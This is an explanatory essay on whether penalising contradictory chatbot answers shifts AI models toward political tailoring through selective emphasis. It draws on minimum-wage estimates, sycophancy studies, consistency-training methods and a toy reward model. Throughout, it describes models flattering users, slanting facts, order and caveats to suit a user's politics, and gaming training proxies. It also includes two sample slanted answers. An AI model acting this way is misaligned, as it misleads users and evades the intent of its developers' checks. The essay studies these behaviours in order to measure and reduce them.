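# Does penalising contradictory answers push AI models to tailor by emphasis instead?

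## How can an answer be tailored to a user without contradicting other answers?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it. When people ask political or economic questions, a model may infer a user's politics from a stated opinion or an earlier remark and shift its answer to match, so the same question can get different answers. Audience tailoring means changing an answer's substance to suit who is asking, when the question and the evidence are the same. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour what the user believes or wants to hear over what the evidence supports. Audience tailoring towards the user's own view is a form of sycophancy.

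A model can tailor an answer through selective emphasis, choosing the facts, their order, the caveats and the level of confidence to suit the user without contradicting its other answers. One remedy for tailoring, a contradiction penalty, targets claim reversal, in which the model asserts something to one user that it denies to another, or drops a claim once the user disagrees. A consistency check compares the model's answers to the same question across users or wordings and counts the conflicts, and the penalty lowers the model's reward in training whenever the check finds one. Researchers want to know whether penalising claim reversal also reduces selective emphasis, leaves it unchanged or encourages it.

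Many differences between answers are harmless. A model can explain inflation in short words to a ten-year-old, or reply in Spanish to a question in Spanish, without changing the substance. The relevant facts can also depend on where the user lives. The federal minimum wage applies in 20 US states, of which Texas is the largest, while Washington state already requires $17.13 an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times column *The Democrats' first 'affordability' remedy should be raising the federal minimum wage* (2026). A Texan and a Washingtonian who ask what a $17 federal minimum would do for them should therefore get different answers. A user who asks for the best case against a policy has also asked a different question from one who wants to know its effects. A rough test for audience tailoring is to change only the user's politics, keeping the question, place, language and reading level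 the same, and see whether the substance of the answer changes.

### One question, two users

A left-leaning and a right-leaning American might each ask a chatbot whether raising the minimum wage leads to job losses. The federal minimum has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and the Los Angeles Times column urged the Congress that meets in January 2027 to raise it.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, appears to have made its latest minimum wage estimate in December 2023. *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023) covers a bill that would have raised the minimum wage to $17 by July 2029. The figures assume the bill would become law in April 2024, which it did not, but CBO's online calculator still uses that analysis.

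Here is a jobs-first answer, for the right-leaning user:

> In 2023 the CBO analysed a bill to raise the federal minimum wage to $17 an hour by July 2029. Its average estimate was that 0.7 million more people would be jobless in 2029. Younger, less educated people would account for a disproportionate share of the job losses. Employers would pass some of their higher costs on to customers. Low-wage workers who kept their jobs would earn more.

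And an incomes-first answer, for the left-leaning user:

> In 2023 the CBO estimated the effects of a bill to raise the federal minimum wage to $17 an hour by July 2029. Affected workers would earn $151 billion more from 2024 to 2033, after subtracting the pay of people who lost work. In 2029, 0.4 million fewer people would be in poverty. Employment that year would fall by 0.5 million on the agency's median estimate. The agency also lowered its earlier estimate of how strongly employment responds to the minimum wage.

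The CBO's report supports every sentence in both answers. The $151 billion is $238 billion in higher pay minus $86 billion in lost pay, after rounding. The two job figures are the average and the median of the agency's 1,000 simulations. The agency used the average, a loss of 0.7 million jobs, as its headline figure. The median, which the true loss is equally likely to be above or below, is lower because a minority of the simulations produced very large losses.

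The chatbot's answers would conflict if it told the right-leaning user, "Yes, a $17 minimum wage would cost jobs," and the left-leaning user, "No, a $17 minimum wage would not cost jobs." The second answer goes against the CBO's central estimate, although the agency sees some chance that employment would rise.

| Pair | Line for the right-leaning user | Line for the left-leaning user | Conflict? |
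|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted | The CBO analysed a $17 bill | The same sentence | No, identical |
| Slanted | 0.7 million more jobless (average) | Employment down 0.5 million (median) | No, two summaries of one set of simulations |
| Slanted | Young and less educated people lose most | Nothing | No, nothing to compare |
| Slanted | Employers pass on some costs | Nothing | No, nothing to compare |
| Slanted | Those who keep their jobs earn more | Pay rises by $151 billion on net | No, the lines agree |
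| Slanted | Nothing | 0.4 million fewer people in poverty | No, nothing to compare |
| Slanted | Nothing | The agency lowered its estimate of the response | No, nothing to compare |
| Reversed | A $17 minimum would cost jobs | A $17 minimum would not cost jobs | Yes |

A crude check might wrongly flag 0.7 and 0.5 in the second row as a contradiction, even though one is an average and the other a median. If the answers left out the words "average" and "median", the flag would be fair. Otherwise the slanted pair passes, and adding more accurate lines to either answer wouldn't change that.

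People did much the same with the CBO report when it came out. The Committee on Education and the Workforce Democrats, in *Raise the Wage Act Will Lift 400,000 People Out of Poverty* (2023), stressed raises for up to 19 million workers. The Washington Examiner, in *Four ways a $17 minimum wage would add insult to injury*, put 700,000 lost jobs at the top of its list. The Washington Examiner piece also wrongly gives a 33% chance that losses would exceed 1.4 million. The CBO's one-third chance is for two outcomes combined, losses above 1.4 million and a rise in employment. Comparing the piece with an accurate account of the range could reveal this error, but it would show nothing wrong with either side's choice of headline.

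### The forms that selective emphasis takes

The slanted pair relies mostly on which facts appear, but a model has several other ways to lean without contradicting itself:

- It can choose the facts. Poverty is missing from the jobs-first answer and prices from the incomes-first one.
- It can choose the order. Two answers could contain exactly the same sentences, one opening with lost jobs and the other with higher pay, and a user who reads only the opening lines would come away with a different impression in each case. A comparison of claims would find the two answers identical.
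- It can place the caveats. The CBO describes the effects on both employment and family income as very uncertain. A model that attaches the warning only to the figure the user will dislike has written nothing untrue.
- It can adjust the stated confidence. Since the median loss is 0.5 million, a model can tell one user that there is an even chance of losing more than half a million jobs, and tell the other that there is an even chance of losing fewer. Both statements follow from the same number.
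- It can recommend different sources. The Common Dreams article *Minimum Wage Increase Must Be 'Core Element' of Affordability Agenda* quotes the Economic Policy Institute, whose experts write that past increases had "little-to-no effect on the number of jobs". The Daily Signal article *Democrats' Minimum Wage Hike Would Make Life Less Affordable* quotes the Employment Policies Institute, which holds that most research over three decades finds job losses. The two institutes even share their initials. A model that sends each user to the congenial one has made no claim about jobs at all.

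The last of these is easy on this topic because the research is divided. The Congressional Budget Office's *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, the page that hosts the calculator, reports that many studies find little or no effect on employment, while many others find substantial reductions.

A five-sentence answer has to leave out most of a report that runs to more than a dozen pages, so selection is not a fault in itself. Either answer above might pass as a fair summary if a user saw it alone. The fault is that the selection follows the user's politics, which shows up only when someone compares answers across users for balance as well as for conflict.

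### Do specialists count it as sycophancy?

Experts mostly consider tailoring by emphasis sycophantic when it favours the user's opinion. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 experts who had written on sycophancy or a related subject, such as personalisation, to rate 24 model behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Presenting information selectively to support the user's stated opinion averaged 1.745, the third-highest score, behind abandoning a correct position under pushback (2.132) and reflecting a user's stance against ethical judgement (1.764). Matching the user's certainty whatever the evidence scored 1.396, giving the user's reading of a subjective matter without other viewpoints scored 1.113, and hedging in the direction of the user's opinion scored 0.915. Giving simpler answers to users who seem less educated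 scored −0.557, which fits the distinction between an answer's delivery and its substance.

The experts rated omissions less uniformly. They considered leaving out other viewpoints sycophantic, but leaving out feedback that might hurt the user's feelings scored only 0.387. More generally, they rated subtle forms of sycophancy about the user's opinions about as sycophantic as open agreement (1.20 against 1.13 on average). For behaviour that concerned the user as a person, they recognised open flattery as sycophantic but were close to neutral on the subtle forms.

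These averages call for some caution because the experts disagreed a good deal. For selective information, a rating one standard deviation below the mean was barely above neutral. The experts were also rating one-line descriptions that stated the slant towards the user, which is harder to recognise in an answer like the incomes-first one.

Research on sycophancy has focused more on open agreement than on subtler forms. Ye and colleagues also reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy from 2023 to 2026 and sorted them by the behaviour they studied, placing some papers in several categories. Open agreement with a user's checkable errors appeared in 44 papers and open agreement with opinions in 30. Subtle forms, such as framing, omission and selective evidence, appeared in 11 papers on checkable claims and 16 on opinions. Several of those 16 deal with personal advice or quarrels between people rather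 than politics. Ye and colleagues do not claim that their review is exhaustive.

A good result on the well-studied forms of sycophancy may not carry over to others. Ye and colleagues point to two benchmarks, or standard tests, that rank the same models in opposite order. SycEval, which challenges models' answers with rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers. ELEPHANT, which scores behaviours such as validating users and accepting their framing in personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least. The benchmarks differ in both subject matter and the behaviour they score, so the comparison is only suggestive.

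The neglected forms may also affect users. Ye and colleagues cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues, with 3,285 participants, that separated validating language from one-sided facts. Validation mainly made the chatbot more enjoyable, while one-sided facts mainly made people's attitudes more extreme.

### Preference training and proxies

Preference training gets much of the blame for sycophancy. In a common version, the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a human or AI rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would pick. Further training then strengthens whatever in the chatbot produced answers that the reward model scored highly. Raters don't have to choose the more accurate answer, so if they tend to like answers that agree with them, the chatbot is rewarded for agreeing.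 Of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 88.7% agreed that preference training is the primary cause of sycophancy, and 74.5% agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses. These are informed opinions, not direct evidence of what raters reward.

The rater's choice is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a quality that developers want but cannot measure directly. Proxies usually work well at first, and among ordinary answers, the ones raters prefer are probably better on the whole. But training favours whatever raises the score. If a behaviour does this without improving the answer, and is easier to learn than a real improvement, training will tend to find it. The more effectively training raises the score, the more the outcome depends on cases where a higher score doesn't mean a better answer. Researchers call the result specification gaming, in which the model satisfies the literal terms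 of its training objective but violates the intent.

A contradiction penalty introduces its own proxy by treating consistent claims as a sign that the model isn't tailoring. Consistency is useful as a measurement, since a model that tells one user yes and another no is certainly tailoring. But it is incomplete as a training target, as the minimum-wage answers show. The penalty lowers the reward for the reversed pair but not for the slanted pair. It also wouldn't lower the reward for a pair of balanced answers that gave both users the job losses and the pay gains in the same order, so the penalty alone doesn't favour the balanced pair over the slanted one.

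## How do developers and researchers test and train for consistent answers?

Chatbots sometimes give different people different answers to the same factual question. According to *Safer for Whom?* (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues put short user profiles before factual questions and found that models answered less accurately when the profile described someone with less education, weaker English or origins outside the United States. The obvious approach is to compare answers across users to find this fault, then train the model to answer everyone alike. How well these methods detect or reduce selective emphasis depends on exactly what they compare.

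### Facts that change with the person asking

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, looked for such differences using real conversations instead of written profiles. They took 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots from a dataset that also records each person's age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. They placed each conversation before each test question, so the model answered as though the same person had just asked it. The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, eligibility for government benefits, starting salaries and politically charged facts, and none of the answers should depend on the user. All except the salary questions called for a yes or no.

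Kearney and colleagues tested two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, and called a question sensitive if the probability of "yes" differed significantly between groups of users. In some subject areas, more than half of the questions were sensitive to whether the user was Black or White, or female or male. On politically charged questions, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and intense ("yes" counted as the liberal answer), older users tended to get more conservative answers, and Hispanic and female users more liberal ones. Black users got more conservative answers than White users, which would not happen if the models were matching their answers to American voting patterns. This may be because the vast majority of Black participants in the dataset come from Africa.

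The shares of sensitive questions overstate how often a user would notice a difference. A shift in the probability of "yes" may not change the answer, and about one question in twenty will pass a 5% significance threshold by chance. For medicine and law, Kearney and colleagues also kept the questions on which the model was least certain, where a small influence is most likely to have a visible effect. The largest salary gap was little more than $400.

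Yes-or-no questions cannot show which facts a model picks. Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency AI*, asked for facts directly. They created 100 synthetic users, each with an age, sex, occupation and short description, and wrote prompts in which each user requested five facts, with sources, on each of 15 topics. They sent these prompts to 19 models and turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each topic, they compared every pair of users' answers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. This gave 4,950 pairs per topic, or 74,250 per model.

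The average score was 0.8656, and individual models ranged from 0.7896 (Mixtral 8x7B) to 0.9065 (Grok-3). Answers about the leaders of the G7 countries were the most alike (0.8953) and answers about the job market the least (0.7865). These scores are hard to interpret on their own. Banyas and colleagues used the average as the pass mark, which compares models with each other but doesn't establish how much similarity is enough. They also left the models' randomness setting at its default, so one user asking twice would probably have received two different lists. The profiles they used mostly described demographics, work and personality, so a low score is not evidence of political tailoring.

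An example from Banyas and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell a contradiction from a difference in emphasis. In one user's answer from Google's small Gemma 3 model, older workers' participation in the labour force was rising steadily. In another user's answer, it had fallen significantly during the pandemic and had been recovering since. Banyas and colleagues class this as a contradiction. "Steadily" does conflict with a fall, but otherwise both answers could describe the same figures, with one leaving out the bad years.

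Much larger shifts appear when users state their politics. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They mainly used multiple-choice survey questions from the Pew Research Center, which had data on how Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning Americans answered. The main comparison changed only the sentence before the question. One version read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", another named a progressive Democrat, and a third had no such sentence. In a follow-up on the 30 most partisan questions, they also asked each model which answer the person asking wanted to hear.

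| Asker | Questions on which the model answered more like Democrats (range across six models, 500 questions) | How often the model picked the Democrats' preferred option as the answer the asker wanted (30 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No identity stated | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative sentence moved the answers about eight times as far as the progressive one. Törnberg and Schimmel measured the movement by Wasserstein distance, the least shifting between answer options needed to turn one pattern of responses into another. Some of the asymmetry is a ceiling effect, because models that already answer like Democrats on three questions in four have little room to go further. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that these default answers are also tailored. When they asked the models to describe the unidentified asker,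 94% of the replies named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. They treat this only as evidence of behaviour, since a model's account of itself may not match what drives its answers.

A model might also take "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer the way a conservative would. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably plays some part, but they point out that the models furthest to the left at the start moved furthest to the right (a correlation of 0.80), whereas a model committed to its views should resist. That argument seems weak to me, because models that simply followed an instruction to sound conservative would also move further right the further left they started. Their question about which answer was wanted is better evidence, because the models chose the Democrats' option when the prompt gave no identity.

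### Four kinds of consistency check

The simplest check is a reversal test. The tester asks a question, then either asks it again with the user's opinion attached or objects to the answer and asks the model to think again. The reversal rate is the share of questions on which the answer changes. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use a variant in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They add a user's preference for a wrong option to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and count how often the model picks that option. The identity audit by Törnberg and Schimmel has the same structure, with a party label in place of an opinion.

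A reversal test checks only whether a model's pick changes, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores perfectly. A multiple-choice test cannot detect selective emphasis, because a single letter has no order, caveats or choice of facts. To score longer answers, the tester first has to reduce each one to a position. The jobs-first and incomes-first answers on the minimum wage both reduce to "employment falls", so the tester counts no reversals.

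Reversal tests can also miss a model that tailors by answering some users and refusing others. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six deployed systems, using scripted users who were identical except for their politics. Each user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked about a topic and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT agreed with every kind of user and Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any of them. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, though it did not move towards the conservatives' view. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems held firm for everyone. A test that dropped refusals and compared only the answers would miss Claude's pattern. Timoneda's measure cannot detect tailoring by emphasis in replies that take no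 side, because he counts them all as refusals, whether the overview is lopsided or balanced.

A persona comparison collects the answers given to many users and scores how well those answers agree. The contradiction version counts conflicting claims, so the slanted minimum-wage answers get a perfect score. The similarity version, which Banyas and colleagues used, gives a perfect score only when everyone gets essentially the same content. Leaving out a fact for some users lowers that score, so the similarity version is more useful for detecting selective emphasis.

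Similarity scores have their own weaknesses. They don't show the direction in which answers differ, so they cannot separate a slant that follows the user's politics from random variation. A tester could address this by comparing how much answers differ between users of opposite politics with how much they differ when the same user asks twice. Embeddings also tend to place sentences about the same subject close together, so "a $17 minimum would cost jobs" and "a $17 minimum would not cost jobs" may score as very similar. Missing answers are also left out of the average. Banyas and colleagues did not score responses that still failed after repeated attempts. Of the failed or empty responses they recorded, 78.7% concerned the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and one DeepSeek model gave no valid answer on it to 83 of the 100 users.

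Paired prompts test whether a model treats two political sides alike. Anthropic's evaluation of even-handedness, as Timoneda describes it, asks for opposing positions on matched prompts. For example, one prompt might ask for the best case for a $17 minimum wage and the other for the best case against it. A grader reads both answers and judges whether the model put the same effort into each, with comparable evidence and no lecture attached to only one. Two equally strong essays for opposite conclusions score perfectly, which is fair because both users asked for advocacy. But the method is poor at detecting audience tailoring, because a model that leans left for left-wing users and equally far right for right-wing users is symmetrical and so scores well.

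With a bias rubric, a grader, often another model, marks each answer separately against a list of faults. OpenAI's evaluation works roughly this way and, Timoneda reports, uses about 500 prompts worded with five different political slants. An answer with none of the listed faults gets a perfect score, whatever answers other users received. If the list includes leaving out a major viewpoint, the grader can catch selective emphasis that a search for contradictions would miss. The grader will still miss a slant small enough to look like ordinary summarising, and the result depends on the grader's idea of which viewpoints deserve space. A tester who averages the marks also can't see whether the slant changes with the user.

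### How consistency training works

The same choice about what to compare comes up in training. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, use the term consistency training broadly, for any method that pushes a model towards similar outputs on related inputs without labelled answers to aim at. They write the general loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

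$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\left[\,d\left(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\ f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ mark two versions of it, for instance with and without the user's opinion. The function $f_\theta$ extracts something from the model with parameters $\theta$, such as its final answer, its full text or an internal state. $d$ measures the distance between the two extracts, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts and versions. The loss is zero when the extracts always match.

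The meaning of "consistent" depends on $f$ and $d$. If $f$ returns only the yes or no, and $d$ is 1 for a mismatch and 0 otherwise, the loss is a reversal rate. If $f$ returns a list of claims and $d$ counts conflicts between two lists, the loss penalises contradictions. If $f$ returns the whole answer, a different order or a missing caveat also adds to the loss.

For audience tailoring, the relevant kind of consistency training teaches a model to answer a prompt containing a user's opinion or identity as it answers the same prompt without it. Irpan and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. Chua and colleagues devised the earlier one, bias-augmented consistency training. Applied to the minimum wage, it would go as follows:

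1. Take a clean prompt: "Does raising the minimum wage lead to job losses?"
2. Have the current model answer it, and keep that answer as the target.
3. Wrap the prompt in a cue: "I'm a conservative and I'm sure these laws kill jobs. Does raising the minimum wage lead to job losses?"
4. Train the model to produce the target when it receives the wrapped prompt.

The loss in the last step is the standard one for teaching a model to reproduce a text. For a target made up of words $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$ (strictly, word fragments called tokens), it is

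$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\left(y_t \mid p_{\text{wrapped}},\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\right)$$

Each word of the target adds more to the training loss the lower the probability the model gave it, based on the wrapped prompt and the words before it. A word given a probability of 1 adds nothing.

The model writes the target itself, so no one has to supply a correct answer. Irpan and colleagues also favour generating fresh targets each time because a fixed collection of answers goes out of date when the developer changes its guidelines, and answers from an older model may be worse than those the current model could write. The method assumes that the model already behaves well on the clean prompt and only needs to keep doing so when the cue appears.

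Activation consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues introduced, acts before the model writes anything. As a model reads a prompt, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The method trains the model so that its activations on the wrapped prompt resemble those that the original model produced on the clean one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\| h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}}) \right\|^2\right]$$

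The symbol $h$ stands for the activations at position $t$ and layer $l$, and $\theta_{\text{init}}$ for the parameters before training, which stay fixed.

Irpan and colleagues first tried the idea without training. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on clean prompts and swapped them in while the model read the wrapped prompts. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the swap. Swapping at only one layer gave 65%. During training, matching the activations at every position made the model's behaviour diverge, so they matched only the text that both prompts end with. In the minimum-wage example, that text would be the question.

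The opinion therefore stays in the prompt, and the model can still use it while composing the answer. Irpan and colleagues mention this, along with factual errors, as a possible reason the swap didn't always work. Activation training limits selective emphasis only indirectly, to the extent that the model's slant forms while it reads the question.

### Comparing claims or matching whole answers

Unlike a contradiction penalty, bias-augmented training would penalise the slanted minimum-wage answers, because both users' prompts have the same target, the clean answer. If the clean answer opens with the pay gains and the job losses together, a model likely to open with lost jobs for the conservative user will give the answer's first sentence a low probability, and the loss will be high. A tendency to leave out poverty, or to attach the uncertainty warning to only one figure, would raise the loss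 in the same way.

The argument holds for the average as well as for single answers. A model's answers to the same prompt vary somewhat, and the targets are samples of those answers. The expected loss is lowest when answers to the wrapped prompt have the same distribution as answers to the clean one. The cue then has no influence on which facts appear, how often, in what order or with how much confidence. Real training only approaches this, and only for cues like those in the training set.

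Matching the whole answer has drawbacks that a contradiction penalty avoids. The loss gives emphasis no special weight, so it can penalise a harmless change of wording as much as a missing caveat. If a cue carries information that ought to change the answer, such as the state a worker lives in, training the model to ignore it makes the answer worse. Irpan and colleagues therefore specify irrelevant cues, but someone has to decide which cues are irrelevant. On a factual question, that is easy for a user's political party but can be harder for their job or religion.

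The clean answer may also be politically slanted. Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest that models treat a prompt with no stated identity as coming from an academic who wants the Democrats' answer, at least when the prompt looks like a survey. Training on such targets would give conservative users the answer that the model tailors to an imagined researcher. Every user would then get the same slant, which would end audience tailoring without producing balance. Africa and Mani point out more generally that consistent answers are not necessarily correct, and that training for agreement may reinforce a bad behaviour if it is stable across the versions compared.

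The choice of training questions matters too. Irpan and colleagues trained against sycophancy on questions from knowledge and reasoning tests in which the user prefers a wrong option. These questions have right answers and few competing viewpoints, so they give a model little practice at keeping its emphasis consistent. The method could constrain emphasis on political questions, but only if the training set includes open questions whose answers can be slanted.

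### Developers' written rules and their tests

The large developers already have written rules that cover more than contradiction. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Under the February 2025 revision, models should avoid steering users with an agenda, default to objectivity and give critical feedback when appropriate, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that the rule on steering prohibits selectively emphasising or omitting key perspectives, so an answer about taxation should present pros and cons. On sycophancy, The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quotes OpenAI as wanting models to act like "a firm sounding board" instead of handing out praise.

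Users can set some of these rules aside. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule, meaning the user may change this default. The rule is aimed at slant the user didn't request. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would stop publishing a post for every revision, so the current wording may differ from these accounts.

The 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, its rules for Claude, lists selective emphasis, technically true statements and misleading framing as ways of creating a false impression that Claude should avoid. The jobs-first answer would break that rule if its selective emphasis misled the user, even though every sentence in it is accurate.

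The companies' political-bias evaluations partly test for this. OpenAI's, from October 2025, counts asymmetric coverage as a fault, meaning that an answer emphasises one perspective or omits others where several are legitimate. Anthropic's, from November 2025, scores how evenly the model treats the two prompts in each pair and whether its answers acknowledge opposing views. The acknowledgement measure is easier to satisfy. The jobs-first answer ends with the point that workers who keep their jobs would earn more, and the incomes-first answer includes the fall in employment, so both could pass.

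Timoneda objects that both evaluations vary the slant of the prompt instead of the user, and do so in a single exchange. A loaded question can deserve a different answer from a neutral one, so a difference between answers is not clear evidence of tailoring. The tests would also miss a model that picks up a user's politics in small talk and then slants its reply to a neutrally worded question. OpenAI has since added a broader set of tests for compliance with the Model Spec, which Guo and Wolfe announced in March 2026 in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. A more direct test could combine OpenAI's rubric, which marks an answer down for lopsided coverage, with Törnberg and Schimmel's design, which changes only the asker's stated identity but records only a letter as the answer.

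## Why might a penalty on contradictions increase selective emphasis?

A contradiction penalty makes one way of pleasing a user expensive and leaves the others alone. The argument that this increases selective emphasis goes as follows:

1. Answers that agree with the user earn more reward.
2. An answer can agree with the user through claim reversal or through selective emphasis.
3. A contradiction penalty makes only claim reversal costly.
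4. Training moves the model towards the cheapest way of earning the reward.

The argument's conclusion is that selective emphasis will rise. Whether the step about the penalty holds depends mostly on how developers design the penalty. The other steps are empirical claims, and any of them could be false for a particular model or group of raters. But even if all four steps hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because they don't establish whether selective emphasis replaces contradictory answers or rises and falls with them.

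### How secure are the premises?

There is evidence that agreement earns reward. According to *PARROT* (2025), a benchmark paper that reviews earlier work, Sharma and colleagues found that reward models favoured answers that match users' beliefs. That finding concerns agreement in general and doesn't show that agreeable emphasis is rewarded. Some sycophancy may also arise before models are trained on reward. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found it in pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, though the result did not hold for OpenAI's models. If a model's agreement comes from pretraining and earns no extra reward, penalising one form of agreement creates no pressure towards another.

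Models have more than one way to agree with users, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) notes that several can occur together in one answer. Considering only contradiction and selective emphasis is therefore a simplification. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most excessive praise is for what users have produced, and suggests that sycophancy often works by exaggerating the quality of their contributions without any change of position. A contradiction penalty wouldn't apply to that either.

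If the check counts only conflicting statements, then by definition the penalty applies only when a model reverses a claim. A check that also compared how strongly each answer supports a claim would penalise some shifts in confidence too. *Pander Score* (2026) defines sycophancy about facts in this graded way, as support for a claim that follows the user's apparent stance more than any new evidence from the user warrants. Bias-augmented consistency training compares whole answers, so this step of the argument doesn't apply to it.

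Whether a penalty on contradictions increases selective emphasis depends on what the model already produces, since training can only strengthen behaviour that appears in its answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a different penalty. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on scores from an existing reward model, minus a penalty for every token in the answer. With the largest penalty, the average answer was 170 tokens long instead of 204. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The same training without the penalty left both at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change.

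The link between the penalised fault and the one that got worse is fairly specific. Hedges add words, so a penalty on length discourages them, and an answer without hedges sounds more confident. The rate of sycophantic answer flips did not change significantly. The experiment therefore supports the claim that penalising one fault can worsen another, but it doesn't suggest that every related fault will get worse.

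### Substitutes and complements

When butter gets more expensive, people buy more margarine, because one replaces the other. When printers get more expensive, people buy less ink. The four premises establish that claim reversal gets more expensive, but they don't say whether selective emphasis is the margarine or the ink. The penalty could have any of these effects:

- **Displacement:** selective emphasis rises because the developer penalises claim reversal.
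- **Residue:** selective emphasis was already present, and the penalty leaves it unchanged.
- **Spillover:** penalising claim reversal also reduces selective emphasis.

The small model below is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. Let $r$ be the amount of claim reversal in a chatbot's answers and $e$ the amount of selective emphasis, where 0 means none. Suppose that training settles wherever this reward is highest:

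$$(r + e) - \frac{r^2 + e^2}{2} - g\,r\,e - L\,r$$

The term $r + e$ rewards agreement, however the chatbot achieves it. The squared terms reduce the value of each additional unit of $r$ or $e$, because raters start to notice a gross slant. $L$ is the contradiction penalty, which applies only to $r$. The term $g\,r\,e$ describes how $r$ and $e$ interact. If $g$ is positive, each adds less value when the other is present, and if $g$ is negative, each adds more. The premises don't constrain $g$.

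At the highest point, a small change in $r$ or $e$ no longer changes the reward, so both derivatives are zero:

$$1 - r - g\,e - L = 0 \qquad\qquad 1 - e - g\,r = 0$$

The equation on the right gives $e = 1 - g\,r$. Substituting this into the one on the left gives

$$r = \frac{1 - g - L}{1 - g^2} \qquad\qquad e = \frac{1 - g + gL}{1 - g^2}$$

This holds when $g$ lies between −1 and 1 and the penalty is no larger than $1 - g$. Claim reversal reaches zero when the penalty equals $1 - g$, and a larger penalty has no further effect. The table compares no penalty with a penalty of 0.5.

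| $g$ | Claim reversal ($r$) | Selective emphasis ($e$) | Total ($r + e$) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 → 0 | 0.67 → 1 | 1.33 → 1 | Displacement |
| 0 | 1 → 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1.5 | Residue |
| −0.5 | 2 → 1.33 | 2 → 1.67 | 4 → 3 | Spillover |

All four premises hold in every row, yet selective emphasis rises only when $g$ is positive.

Total tailoring falls in every row, including the one with displacement, where the increase in selective emphasis offsets half of the fall in claim reversal. So even if displacement happens, the penalty doesn't necessarily backfire. That depends on how much harm each kind of tailoring does. With $g = 0.5$, the penalty would leave users worse off if a unit of selective emphasis did more than twice the harm of a unit of claim reversal, perhaps because it is harder to spot.

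The fall in total tailoring also depends on the model treating the two kinds of tailoring alike. Suppose instead that claim reversal earns a higher reward at first, but the reward for selective emphasis diminishes more slowly, so that the reward is $2r + e - r^2 - 0.2e^2 - 0.5\,r\,e - L\,r$. A penalty of 0.75 then eliminates claim reversal, but selective emphasis rises from 1.82 to 2.5 and total tailoring from 2.36 to 2.5. A penalty can therefore increase total tailoring, though this requires stronger assumptions than the four premises.

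In the original model, $e = 1 - g\,r$, so selective emphasis is always 1 once claim reversal is gone, whatever the value of $g$. Spillover from a contradiction penalty can therefore remove the selective emphasis that came with claim reversal, but not what the chatbot would use on its own. By contrast, halving the reward for agreement (the $r + e$ term), with no penalty, halves both kinds of tailoring for every value of $g$.

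### What would make them substitutes or complements?

A left-leaning user who is told that a $17 minimum wage would not cost jobs may already be satisfied. Opening with the pay gains then adds little, so $g$ is positive. If the penalty stops the model from giving that false answer, choosing facts the user likes becomes the main way left to please them, and the reward for doing so rises.

On the other hand, leaving out contrary evidence can make a false verdict more convincing. If the chatbot denies that jobs would be lost and then gives the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of the losses, the answer looks like a mistake, so a rater would probably prefer the denial without the estimate. Here $g$ is negative, and a chatbot that no longer makes the denial gains less from omitting the estimate.

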